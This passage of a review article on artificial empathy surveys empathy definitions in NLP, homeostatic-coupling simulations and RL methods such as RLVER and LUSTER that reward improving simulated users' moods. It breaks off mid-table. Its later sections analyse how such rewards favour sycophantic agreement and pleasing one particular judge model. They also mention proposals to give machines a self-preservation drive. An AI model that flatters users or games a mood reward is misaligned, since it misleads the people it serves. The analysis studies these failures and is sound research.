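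Human listeners also use a small stock of phrases. "Sorry", "oh" and "hear" were their three most common words in reply to both sad and devastated speakers. From those words alone, a model could learn that both kinds of speaker need sympathy without learning that devastated speakers need more. A model can also use a stock phrase in the wrong place, as when one trained model replied that it was glad to hear it after a speaker mentioned that someone had come to their door with a gun.

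The tests were fairer than CARE's in one respect, because they used only stories from speakers who were not in the training data. The same listeners could still appear in both the training and test data. The raters were also still observers, and the speakers did not judge whether the models had understood them.

### What counts as empathy in language research

Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, examined how 48 papers defined and measured empathy. Twenty-eight gave no definition or only a vague one, and 19 measured it with a single rating of its emotional side. They argued that much of the field treated empathy as recognising an emotion and answering in a matching tone. This neglects cognitive empathy, such as working out how the situation looks to the other person. It also poorly describes how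 people behave, since listeners often respond to sadness or anger with a question. They recommended comparing an observer's inferences with what the person reports feeling, and knew of no language research that had done so.

Vague definitions of empathy cause practical problems. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model on one of 18 empathy-related tasks helped when it was then trained on another. How detailed a task's definition of empathy was, and how closely its labels matched that definition, predicted the effect better than the amount of data or the similarity of the texts. The study classes predicting the emotion labels in EmpatheticDialogues as only "adjacent" to empathy, because those labels record what the speaker's story was about, not how well anyone responded.

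### When should a robot respond?

Systems that use language models also have to decide when to respond with empathy, as CARE did, because these models can produce sympathy for almost any remark. *When and How to Express Empathy in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Arzate Cruz, Montiel-Vazquez and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called whEE for Haru, a small tabletop robot. whEE classifies each remark as seeking empathy, providing empathy or neither. If someone is seeking empathy, the system instructs a language model to respond with strong emotion, understanding and curiosity. Otherwise Haru talks as usual.

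The researchers argue that constant empathy could wear people out. They cite studies of medical students and nurses, among other evidence, but these groups mostly give empathy, and people may not tire of receiving it in the same way. An agent that holds back may also irritate people. Lim and Yalçin report that the players who found the game character MAX's cheering odd were irritated most by a version with no emotions.

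To train and test classifiers, the team combined 54,249 remarks from social media, a network for cancer survivors and EmpatheticDialogues. They also recorded 79 conversations with Haru in the room, in which two of the researchers told emotional stories and 12 volunteers replied as if they were strangers, co-workers or close friends. Another 164 remarks came from video calls between children in four countries.

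The team measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. RoBERTa, a language model trained on the labelled remarks, scored 0.78 on similar remarks but only 0.59 on the conversations with Haru present. Llama 3.3, which worked from written instructions, scored 0.55 on the remarks and 0.66 on the conversations with Haru. RoBERTa's imitation evidently depended a good deal on where its examples came from, and even Llama's score of 0.66 leaves many errors.

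The labels are a larger problem. Everything the storytellers said in the recorded conversations counted as seeking empathy because they were the storytellers. The speaker's opening remark in the EmpatheticDialogues material counted for the same reason. But someone describing a surprise party may want the listener to share their joy or to ask about the party, and nobody asked the speakers which they wanted. whEE chose the empathetic style for 166 of 308 remarks, and the researchers have yet to test with users whether it chose the right ones.

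### What the copy inherits

Imitation is a good way to learn customary responses, such as congratulating someone on a promotion or saying sorry about a loss. Custom is useful because it reflects what many people have found acceptable, and an agent can learn it without accurately reading any one person's feelings. Imitation works less well when someone's feelings differ from what an observer would expect.

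El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on observers' labels of podcast speech, then tested them on monologues whose speakers had rated their own emotions. Their agreement score is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. It also falls when the ratings rise and fall together but differ in average or spread. One model that used the sound of the voice scored 0.48 against observers' ratings of arousal, but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. For valence, most of the models scored around 0.3 against the speakers' ratings.

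The human observers had done no better. Their labels showed no agreement with the speakers on arousal and about 0.3 on valence, so more training on the same labels would probably not help much. Agreement on valence was higher when the content mattered personally to the speaker. It rose from close to zero on the monologues that a language model judged least significant to 0.8 on the most significant, perhaps because people show more of what they feel about things that matter to them.

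Observers can easily misread what someone feels. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports cases in which customers said they were annoyed but outside readers labelled their messages neutral. An agent trained on the readers' labels would learn to label polite annoyance as neutral.

People may also understand someone well but reply badly. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people offered support to a language model that described realistic troubles. The participants reported feeling empathy but systematically failed to express it. An agent trained on their messages would copy this failure, because the messages don't show the empathy they felt.

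Reviewers can remove the worst examples. For *EmplifAI* (2026), a Japanese collection of supportive medical conversations, two research assistants looked for replies that were harmful or missed the point. The paper's examples include three replies to a patient who is angry that a doctor doesn't care. One supporter agrees and recommends punching the doctor, another agrees that all doctors are like that, and a third imagines how sad and lonely the patient must be. The third reply would be kind to someone who felt that way, but this patient is angry. Reviewers are observers too, though, and can only catch misreadings that show in the text.

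Copying can also exaggerate a habit. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) sorted the content of supportive messages into ten tactics, such as validating feelings, giving advice and asking questions. In both of its studies, language models and people answered Reddit posts. In the first, the models' order of preference among the tactics was nearly the same as people's, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, but the models varied much less. Around 90% of their replies followed one opening pattern, restating the problem and validating the feeling before moving on to advice or information, compared with 61% of human replies. Two of the three models asked a question in fewer than 6% of replies, and none shared an experience of its own, which 17% of people did.

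Readers still rated the models' replies as more empathetic than people's, at about 4.2 against 3.7. A good formula can evidently work well once, but it may be less effective over a long conversation. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) argue that current models cannot vary their approach as a conversation develops. Sounding supportive is also different from listening. In *Are You Listening to Me?* (2025), an expert concluded that a chatbot trained for empathetic listening had attempted the role but was judgmental and did little to explore the user's feelings.

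Newer systems often copy other models instead of people. *ER-EDF* (2026) describes training data for models that respond to speech. A text-only language model wrote the empathetic replies from transcripts of recorded conversations, and human annotators checked them. The researchers worried that replies centred on emotional support would sound mechanical, so they also had the model write a set with more proportionate empathy.

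The writer of those replies never heard the recordings, just as CARE's empathisers never heard the hunters. Agents now have much better access to such cues. The robot in *Closing the Affective Loop* (2026) bases its replies on changes in the speaker's words and face. But better input helps an imitator only if the examples it copies depend on that input. If a transcript reads "I'm fine" and the example reply is "Glad to hear it", an agent trained only to reproduce that reply will learn to give it no matter how flat the voice sounds.

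## Can an agent read others' feelings from its own?

An agent can copy sympathetic replies without having any state of its own that a person's distress affects. Some researchers think this is the wrong way to build empathy. They want to give machines something to lose, so that the machines have states comparable to need and relief. A machine could then use those states to judge how others are doing, and the states could also give it a reason to help.

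### The case for vulnerable machines

Living things survive by keeping conditions such as body temperature and energy within certain limits, a process called homeostasis. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) describes feelings as mental expressions of the body's state that help regulate behaviour. Machines usually pursue goals that somebody else gave them, but Man and Damasio suggest that an intelligent agent should have its own goal of self-preservation. If it had to keep something like a body in working order, it might gain a source of motivation and a way of judging its actions, similar to feelings.

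Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a machine with feelings of its own would have to sense its internal state, and that progress in soft robotics could supply the raw materials. Li and colleagues describe a very simple existing version, in which iCub robots sense their battery level and move less, and more cautiously, as it drops. This behaviour developed because a flat battery would keep the robots from finishing their task, without anyone labelling it as anxiety.

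Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, applied the idea to empathy in *Preventing antisocial robots*. They argue that work on artificial empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour by concentrating on understanding emotions and performing suitable reactions. Crable explains in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that human sociopaths can also learn how to react to other people's emotions, but that this knowledge does little to stop them from doing harm. Christov-Moore and colleagues conclude that AI must itself be vulnerable and fully empathic.

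A vulnerable agent, such as one with a battery to protect, has a reason to protect others only if its own state also depends on how they are doing. Yoshida and Man (2025) tested the effect of this dependence in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*.

### A feeding game

The first simulation resembles experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food. The other, the partner, has none and no way to get any. Each agent is either fed or hungry. At every step, a fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry, and a hungry agent stays hungry until it eats. The possessor chooses at each step between eating, which leaves it fed, and passing food, which leaves the partner fed. The game ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

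The possessor learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that comes from changes in its own condition. Its drive, *D*, measures how far it is from the state it should be in, and its reward, *r*, is the reduction in drive from one step to the next:

*r* = *β*(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁)

*β* is a constant that sets the scale. In this game, the drive is the negative logarithm of how desirable a state is, and the researchers set this desirability at 0.95 for being fed and 0.05 for being hungry. So the drive is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when the agent is fed, and −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, when it is hungry. With *β* = 1, the agent loses the difference, 2.94, in reward when it becomes hungry and gains the same amount when it eats while hungry.

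Homeostatic coupling adds the partner's drive to the possessor's:

*D* = *D*ₛ + *w* × *D*ₚ

*D*ₛ is the possessor's own drive, *D*ₚ is the partner's, and *w* is the weight given to the partner's drive. Yoshida and Man used *w* = 0.5.

A single-step calculation, ignoring later steps, illustrates the effect. If the possessor is fed and the partner is hungry, passing food ends the partner's hunger, which is worth 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47 to the possessor. But by not eating, the possessor runs a 10% risk of becoming hungry, an expected loss of 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29. Its net gain from passing is therefore 1.18. Without coupling, the possessor gains nothing from ending the partner's hunger, so passing brings only the expected loss of 0.29. The table gives the results for all four combinations.

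| Possessor | Partner | Gain from passing instead of eating, with coupling | Without coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | Hungry | +1.18 | −0.29 |
| Fed | Fed | −0.15 | −0.29 |
| Hungry | Hungry | −1.47 | −2.94 |
| Hungry | Fed | −2.80 | −2.94 |

Given these figures, a coupled agent that has food should pass it to its partner only when the partner is hungry and the agent is not. When both are hungry, the agent should eat first, because its partner's hunger counts half as much as its own.

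### Seeing a need and sharing it

Yoshida and Man trained four kinds of possessor. The first had neither cognitive nor affective empathy. The second had cognitive empathy, meaning it could see whether its partner was hungry, but its drive wasn't coupled to its partner's. The third had affective empathy, meaning its drive was coupled to its partner's, but it couldn't see its partner's state. The fourth had both kinds of empathy.

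The possessors without coupling rarely passed food, and being able to see the partner's hunger made no difference. The partner's death ended the game for both of them, but this didn't lead them to share because reward was given for reductions in drive, not for time alive. Both kinds of coupled possessor learned to share, and their games lasted much longer.

The coupled possessor that couldn't see its partner passed food very often, in case its partner was hungry. By the same one-step calculation, passing is worthwhile for a fed possessor whenever the chance that its partner is hungry exceeds about 11%, and that chance reaches 19% two steps after the partner's last meal. Coupling gave the possessor a reason to help, but the possessor with both kinds of empathy could also see its partner's need, and it was more likely to pass food when its partner was actually hungry.

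The same pattern appeared in two more complicated worlds. In one, an agent had to fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and carry it to a partner trapped at the other. In the other, both agents could move around a field, and each had a small chance of an accident that left it unable to move until its partner fed it. Agents with coupled drives learned to bring food to an immobilised partner, but agents without coupling did not, even when they could see the partner's energy level.

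### How an agent learns to read its partner

In all of these tests, the simulation supplied the partner's true energy level. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, had reported the same experiments and suggested that agents might instead infer each other's states from emotional behaviour. The 2025 version tries this with a network called a self-decoder.

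1. A fixed network turns each agent's energy level into an expression, which is a list of five numbers that the other agent can see. The network's weights are random, but they are the same for both agents.
2. The possessor knows its own energy level and sees its own expression. It trains the self-decoder to work backwards from the expression to the energy level, by reducing the squared error between the decoder's answer and the truth.
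3. It applies the trained decoder to its partner's expression, as if the expression were its own.
4. It works out the partner's drive from the decoded energy level, and adds half of that drive to its own.

The idea resembles simulation theory in cognitive science. As *Artificial Empathy* (2026) describes it, people understand others by putting themselves in their place and using their own decision-making, without needing a separate theory of how minds work. The French robot in the mirroring experiment also labeled a face with its own state, but it needed a person to imitate it first. The self-decoder can work without imitation if its partner expresses itself the same way the agent does.

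Yoshida and Man tested the decoder in the feeding game and in the row of five positions, which they call the grid world. Energy in the grid world is a continuous quantity with an ideal value of 0. An agent loses 0.003 at each step and gains 0.1 from a meal, and its drive is the square of its energy level. The run ends if either agent's energy falls below −1 or rises above 1, so overfeeding can also end the run. The table shows how many steps both agents survived, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs.

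| Possessor's empathy | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive only | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective only | 2147 ± 558 | 1628 ± 795 |
| Both | 2812 ± 368 | 1182 ± 791 |

A partner that started at 0 and received no food would last about 333 steps, so the possessors with only cognitive empathy evidently let their partners starve. Those with both kinds of empathy and a trained decoder kept their partners alive about eight times as long. In the first and last rows, the possessor's policy received the decoded energy level as an input. Giving the policy the partner's raw expression instead made little difference as long as the decoder that fed the drive had been trained.

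Untrained decoders worked better than the researchers expected. An untrained decoder is a random network, so its estimates of the partner's energy should be worthless, but coupled possessors that used one kept their partners alive for well over 1,000 steps on average. With affective empathy alone, the intervals for trained and untrained decoders overlap so much that the benefit of training is uncertain. The feeding game showed no similar effect, and Yoshida and Man suspect that the continuous energy levels explain the difference.

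One possible explanation is that a random decoder still produces a number that changes whenever the partner eats. If feeding the partner happens to move that number towards 0, the possessor's drive falls and it learns to keep feeding, but if the number moves away from 0, it learns not to. Some runs would therefore go well and others badly, which would explain the wide intervals. In any case, a partner's long survival is not good evidence that the possessor has read the partner accurately.

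### When the partner is different

In these experiments, a decoder that works on the agent itself must also work on its partner, because both turn energy into expressions in exactly the same way. Yoshida and Man justify this design on the grounds that animals of one species probably have similar mechanisms for expressing emotion, but people differ from one another much more than two copies of a network do.

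Suppose, for illustration, that expression is proportional to energy and that a partner shows half as much as the possessor would in the same state. If the partner's energy is −0.6, its expression is the one the possessor would have at −0.3, so the possessor infers half the actual deviation. Since drive is the square of the deviation, the possessor infers only a quarter of the partner's drive, 0.09 instead of 0.36.

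The error can change what the possessor does. Suppose its energy is −0.2 and it has one meal. Eating the meal would reduce its own drive from 0.04 to 0.01, a gain of 0.03. Giving the meal to the partner would reduce the partner's drive from 0.36 to 0.25, which is worth about 0.055 to the possessor at *w* = 0.5, so it should pass the meal. But it predicts that the partner's drive would fall only from 0.09 to about 0.06, which is worth about 0.014, so it eats the meal even though its partner is three times as far from the ideal.

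The possessor's estimate would still track the partner's energy, but it would be badly calibrated. Training would not reveal this, because the decoder's error measures only how well it reads the possessor's own expressions, and that error could be zero.

A difference in baseline would cause another kind of mistake. If a partner at 0 looks the way the possessor looks at −0.3, the possessor will keep feeding the partner until the partner's real energy is about 0.3. A robot that associates a flat voice with its own low battery would keep assuming that someone who always talks that way is exhausted. An agent could reduce both kinds of error by learning what is normal for each person.

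It is harder to correct for people who hide their feelings. The simulated partners cannot do this, because a fixed network produces their expressions. A person can smile when unhappy, and an agent that smiles only when all is well will read that smile as a sign that all is well. A person can also exaggerate, and if needs count in proportion to their square, showing twice the real need makes it count four times as much. Even observers who share a human body with the person can misread them, as they did when judging speakers' arousal in El-Tawil and colleagues' study.

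Machines and people also have different states to express. The self-decoder can only output an energy level, so it would interpret a grieving person's face as some degree of hunger. A more elaborate robot might have a dozen internal variables, but it could still recognise only feelings that correspond to one of them. A low battery has no natural expression that looks or sounds like a human one. Designers would have to choose an expression for it, unless the robot acquired one from its caregivers, as MEI did. *Why care resists coding* (2026) cites a similar warning from the ethics of care, that empathy risks projection and misrecognition.

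### Judging others by one's own rewards

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) applies the same principle to what happens to others instead of how they look. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. It then watches another agent and estimates the reward it would have received in that agent's place. This estimate feeds into a social preference, such as wanting others to do well or disliking inequality.

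In one game, an agent loses 1 point when it pulls a lever. If enough agents pull together, a door opens and every agent standing at it gains 10 points. Agents that maximize only their own reward never learn to pull. With five agents, the best possible total is 17. The best of the agents that estimated others' rewards from their own reached that total, as did agents given everyone's real rewards.

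The method relies on the agent's own history. An agent recognises the value of the open door because it has gone through it. In one version, agents that had never gone through the door saw no reward in anyone else's position, and began to cooperate only after the researchers added an estimate of future rewards. In another game, some agents must clean a river so that apples will grow. An agent that only cleaned might forget the value of an apple, so the researchers had each agent keep practising on its own past rewards.

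The researchers also used the second game to test what happens when agents value things differently. Two of the five agents received 2 points per apple instead of 1. The other three could not know this and assumed an apple was worth the same to everyone. The group still cooperated and shared its rewards more evenly than groups whose members could see the real rewards.

However, the test could not have shown much harm from misjudging values, because even the agents with access to the real rewards did not give more apples to those who valued them more. Mohamed and colleagues leave open whether their method would mislead agents that did act on such differences. They also say that it cannot handle agents whose rewards come from entirely different events, as is the case for a robot and a person. They suggest that an agent could start from its own rewards and revise its estimate of others' rewards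 based on what they do.

When agents could see only the area around each other, they still estimated others' immediate rewards accurately but misjudged others' prospects. In groups whose members disliked inequality, cooperation collapsed because agents reacted to differences in fortune that did not exist.

### Could a suitable goal replace shared states?

Some people would rather have a robot that understands feelings without having any. *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* found this view in seven survey responses (8.3%). One participant did not care whether a robot could feel pain, but wanted it to understand how pain affects people differently.

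The mathematics of coupling suggests that a robot with an explicit goal of helping could be just as helpful as one whose drive is coupled to its partner's. Putting the coupled drive into the reward formula gives the possessor's own reward plus half the reward its partner would have received. Yoshida and Man's 2024 version describes coupling as a term in the agent's reward function. A designer could write the same term as a goal, "reduce the partner's hunger", without mentioning shared feelings. The possessor with cognitive empathy failed because its goal had nothing to do with its partner. The experiment did not include an agent that both knew its partner's state and had an explicit goal of helping.

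*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) comes close to supplying the missing case. Its agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent predicts its opponent's next move and gives the opponent's points a weight *λ*, from 0 for complete selfishness to 1 for complete selflessness. The model includes no emotional sharing. Better prediction did not produce cooperation when *λ* was 0, but the agents kept cooperating when both had a high enough *λ*.

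Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, argues that coupling is more than a renamed reward for helping. Sanyal hand-built a small controller, with no learning, that adds a partner's distress to the agent's own before the agent evaluates its options. The combined distress changes the agent's valence, arousal and estimate of its resources. The agent then picks the option that it predicts will leave it in the best state.

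In a one-step test, an agent with an energy level of 0.55 holds food while its partner has 0.20. The agent eats the food unless the coupling strength exceeds about 0.91, in which case it gives the food to its partner. Without coupling, the agent ends at 0.79 and its partner at 0.19. With a coupling strength of 0.95, they end at 0.54 and 0.44. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal cut the coupling or gave it a false value for the partner's energy. As in the earlier experiments, access to the partner's true state had no effect by itself.

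Sanyal cleanly replicates the difference between seeing a need and sharing it, but part of his result was built into the design. He acknowledges that without coupling, information about the partner cannot affect his controller's decisions, and that observation might support helping in richer systems. He also did not compare coupling with an explicit goal of helping, so his results don't show that shared states achieve anything such a goal could not.

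Supporters of vulnerable machines would probably reply that a written goal covers only what its author thought of. Crable quotes Damasio saying that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself", and reports a colleague's point that nobody can foresee every decision a flexible system will make. An agent that registered harm to others as harm to itself would have a reason to avoid harm in situations its designers never imagined.

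This is a good argument against long lists of rules, but a weaker one against a general goal such as reducing other people's distress. Coupling also requires designers to decide which of a person's states count and how much. An agent's own states seem more useful as a source of knowledge. The possessor got training data from its own hunger, and the agents in the lever game recognised a reward because they had once received it. But that knowledge is reliable only to the extent that the agent resembles whoever it is reading.

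An agent that cares about others can be exploited, however the designer made it care. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with *λ* = 0.5 that faces a constant defector values cooperating at 2.5 (half of the opponent's 5 points) and defecting at 1, so it keeps cooperating and earns nothing. Albarracin and colleagues likewise found that when one agent was much more empathic than the other, the less empathic agent exploited it.

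Vulnerability also creates a risk that a machine will put its own needs first. In the one-step calculation, a coupled agent with food eats before it feeds a hungry partner. When Sanyal made it harder to stay alive in a longer task, the agent did not rescue its partner in the time available at any coupling strength he tried. A machine might also really suffer, and *Artificial consciousness* reports that this possibility has prompted a proposal for a moratorium on research into conscious machines until 2050.

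## What does an agent learn when it is rewarded for improving someone's mood?

The agents in the feeding game helped a hungry partner because their designers had added the partner's hunger to their own. A designer can instead give the agent no needs of its own and make another person's mood its only reward. This agent doesn't have to copy empathetic people, but it does need thousands of conversations, many of them bad, so researchers usually train it on simulated users.

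### A simulated user with a hidden wish

Wang, Ma and colleagues (July 2025) took this approach at the Chinese technology company Tencent in *RLVER*, short for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model that anyone can download, to comfort simulated users. These users came from a chatbot test that the same group had published two months earlier in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). By default, the language model DeepSeek-V3 plays them.

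Each user has a persona (a name, age, job, hobbies and way of speaking) and a detailed story about something that has gone wrong. The user also has one of eight hidden intentions, which they may hint at but not reveal. Four are mainly about feelings. The user wants someone to listen, empathise deeply, praise specific things they did, or agree that they were not at fault. The other four are about the problem, and the user wants advice, a critical analysis of what went wrong, an explanation of why other people acted as they did, or help in reflecting on the incident. The story comes with notes on which kinds of reply will raise or lower this user's mood.

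A conversation then goes as follows.

1. The simulated user starts talking about the trouble.
2. The model in training replies.
3. DeepSeek-V3 works through a fixed set of questions about the reply: what it was trying to do, whether it suits the hidden intention, and what this person would think and feel. It finishes with a number from −10 to +10.
4. The program adds this number to the user's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100.
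5. The simulated user answers in a way that fits the new score, for instance more negatively when it is low.
6. The conversation ends when the score reaches 100, when it falls too low, or after 10 turns. (The paper's list of settings gives 8 turns.)

The reward for the whole conversation is

*r* = *e*ₜ / 100

where *e*ₜ is the final emotion score. As an illustration, suppose a user starts at 50 and four replies change the score by +6, −4, +8 and +5. The user ends at 65 and the model's reward is 0.65. That number alone does not show that the second reply made things worse.

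The team used 500 scenarios for training and 100 others for testing, and spread both fairly evenly over the eight intentions. They tried two learning algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how far the model can change in one update. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the model hold several conversations from the same starting point (four in this study) and makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the better ones. With each algorithm, they trained one version that replied directly and another that first wrote out its thoughts about how to reply.

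### What changed during training

The table gives the results as of mid-2025, with two commercial models for comparison. "Reached 100" is the share of supportive conversations that ended with the user's mood at the top of the scale, and "Below 10" is the share that ended with it near the bottom.

| Model | Supportive conversation | Reached 100 | Below 10 | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
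| PPO, direct reply | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, reasoning first | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, direct reply | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, reasoning first | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

In supportive conversation, the best version of the small model caught up with GPT-4o. In general chat, where users wanted to discuss an interest or waited for the model to lead, it improved less and remained almost 19 points behind GPT-4o. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) reported the same main scores when they later presented *RLVER* at a conference.

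Other skills changed little. The best version's score went from 77.8 to 76.6 on a set of mathematics problems, from 26.7 to 28.0 on programming, and from 70.4 to 68.6 on following instructions.

Reasoning before each reply added 17.5 points with PPO but only 3.7 with GRPO. A language model judged the PPO version with reasoning better at recognising emotions and underlying needs, and the PPO version without reasoning better at practical suggestions. The models that replied without reasoning also tended to settle on safe phrases such as "You're not alone".

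DeepSeek-V3 then labelled the strategies in the models' replies. In the PPO version with reasoning, deep empathy became more than eight times as common during training, and praise also increased. Advice and problem analysis stayed rare. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reward steered the model away from shallow solutions and towards genuine empathy. But in half of the training scenarios, the user wanted advice, analysis or help with reflection. A model that recognised those wishes might have offered that help more often, so this one may have learned that warmth was usually enough to earn the reward.

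### How far to trust a simulated mood

The word "verifiable" comes from training on mathematics, where a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. A simulated user's mood has no correct value. Wang and colleagues call the mood score verifiable because each change follows from written reasoning that people can inspect, whereas many reward systems are neural networks that output only a number. They argue that this transparency and the variety of simulated users make the reward harder to game. They also found that higher scores did not depend on longer replies, which rules out only one way to game the reward. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, call empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable" because there is no single right reply.

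The main evidence for the score's validity comes from Zhang and colleagues. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, fill in a short form of the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire that counselling researchers use to measure how understood and accepted a client feels. Chatbots that left simulated users in a better mood also did better on the questionnaire (a correlation of 0.82) and in ratings of the conversations themselves (0.79). But DeepSeek-V3 produced all of these numbers. It wrote the user's inner thoughts, set the user's mood, and then used those same thoughts to answer the questionnaire. The correlations therefore show that its outputs were consistent with each other, but not that they match how people feel.

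Zhang and colleagues also compared the rankings of ten chatbots when different language models played the user. The ranking with DeepSeek-V3 as the user had rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94 with the rankings from three other models, so the order does not depend much on which model plays the user.

In a more independent check, four human annotators looked at 100 conversations at the point where the simulated user was about to react, and judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall. DeepSeek-V3's answer matched an individual annotator's 85.3% of the time on average and the majority's 90% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. This is decent evidence that the score moves in the direction observers expect (tracking). The check did not test whether a change of +8 should have been +3 (calibration), although the reward depends on the size of the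 changes. Because the user was fictional, the annotators also could not check their judgments against a real person's account of their mood.

Using the score as a training target creates a further problem. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both RLVER's training and its main test, so the model could succeed partly by learning which replies DeepSeek-V3 scores highly. In September 2026, Huang and colleagues tested RLVER with three other language models as judges, and on two further tests. EQ-Bench 3 measures emotional intelligence through role-play and the analysis of transcripts, and EMPA measures whether support suits the person over a whole conversation. Each table cell gives the model's scores before and after RLVER.

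| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient Benchmark (RLVER's own test) | 9.1 → 46.5 | 7.6 → 53.1 | 31.9 → 65.0 |
| EQ-Bench 3 | 42.5 → 44.2 | 43.4 → 44.0 | 32.1 → 32.0 |
| EMPA | 15.4 → 26.1 | 16.0 → 14.7 | 23.0 → 19.2 |

When other judges score the first test, the gain shrinks from 66 points to between 33 and 46. The trained model barely improves on EQ-Bench 3, and on EMPA two of the three judges scored it lower than the untrained one. Huang and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, and differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. Still, the results suggest that RLVER mostly taught the model to please a certain kind of simulated user.

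PERM, another recent method, rewards a model for meeting fixed criteria drawn from psychology, and had nearly the opposite result. The model's score on the Sentient Benchmark stayed about the same, but it beat RLVER on EQ-Bench 3 with all three judges. The two tests evidently measure different skills.

### A better mood without a better reading

RLVER gives the model the full reward for a reply that improves the user's mood, even if the model misread the user completely. It doesn't require the model to estimate how the user feels, so an accurate reading is rewarded only if it leads to a reply that improves the user's mood.

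In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wants to hear that they were not at fault. The model earns a higher reward in these conversations by agreeing, whether or not the user's story supports it, so the training design rewards sycophancy. The variety of users limits this habit, because someone who wants a critical analysis will react badly to easy agreement. To do well with both kinds of user, the model has to work out which kind it is talking to.

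How much effort this is worth depends on what a generic reply would earn. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the users want advice and half want someone to listen. A reply that suits the user raises the score by 8, one that suits the other kind lowers it by 6, and a warm but vague reply raises it by 4 for everyone. If the model identifies the user's wish with probability *p*, a tailored reply earns on average

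8*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 6

Acting on its reading of a person's mood gets a model an average reward of more than 4, the reward for being vaguely kind, only if the probability *p* that the reading is correct is above about 0.71. A model that reads people correctly 65% of the time, which is better than chance, would get more reward by ignoring what it had learned and being vaguely kind.

RLVER's standard users sometimes reward general encouragement that misses their hidden intention. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained models with harder users, who needed their actual wish addressed and revealed less about themselves. These users responded well to 33% of strategies, compared with 52% for the standard users. If vague warmth earned no reward in the illustration, tailoring would be the better strategy whenever *p* was above 0.43, so one might expect harder users to produce a model that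 reads people better.

Training with harder users produced worse models than training with standard ones. On the standard test, the PPO version with reasoning scored 66.4 after training with harder users and 79.2 after training with standard ones. Without reasoning, the scores were 19.8 and 61.7. Models trained with standard users also scored higher when tested with harder ones (59.6 against 44.7 with reasoning, and 47.7 against 25.9 without). Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model rarely produces a reply that a demanding, reserved user likes, and so has little to learn from. With reasoning, training with harder users did improve the model's insight and empathy over the untrained model, but not its practical suggestions, probably because few conversations reached that stage.

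An agent most needs to recognize the feelings of people who hide them, such as someone who says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, but these people also give it the least feedback to learn from.

### Rewarding a reply for beating its alternatives

A person's mood at the end of a conversation depends on the person as well as on the agent's replies. Someone furious about a lost booking may stay unhappy whatever the agent does. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) deal with this by comparing each reply with others the agent could have given at the same moment.

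Their system, LUSTER, helps people with tasks such as finding and booking a restaurant. Unlike RLVER, it makes an explicit reading. It first assigns the user one of seven emotional states, such as dissatisfied or apologetic, then looks up the information it needs, and then chooses one of five manners, such as compassionate or enthusiastic, before writing its reply. During training it writes several alternative replies. A simulated user reacts to each one, and the program counts a positive emotion as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The reward for a reply is

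*r* = (*m* − *M*) / *s*

where *m* is the value for this reply, *M* is the average over the alternatives, and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they differ. Suppose three of four replies leave an angry user angry and the fourth calms the user to neutral. The values are −1, −1, −1 and 0, with an average of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The calming reply earns about +1.73, and the others earn −0.58 each. The agent gets credit for calming the user even though nobody ended up happy. If all the replies produce the same emotion, the program discards the example.

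LUSTER can also receive a reward for completing the task. The researchers tested the two rewards separately and together on two small language models, with 3,000 simulated conversations for each system. Sentiment is the simulated user's average emotion on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Training | Llama: tasks completed | Llama: sentiment | Phi: tasks completed | Phi: sentiment |
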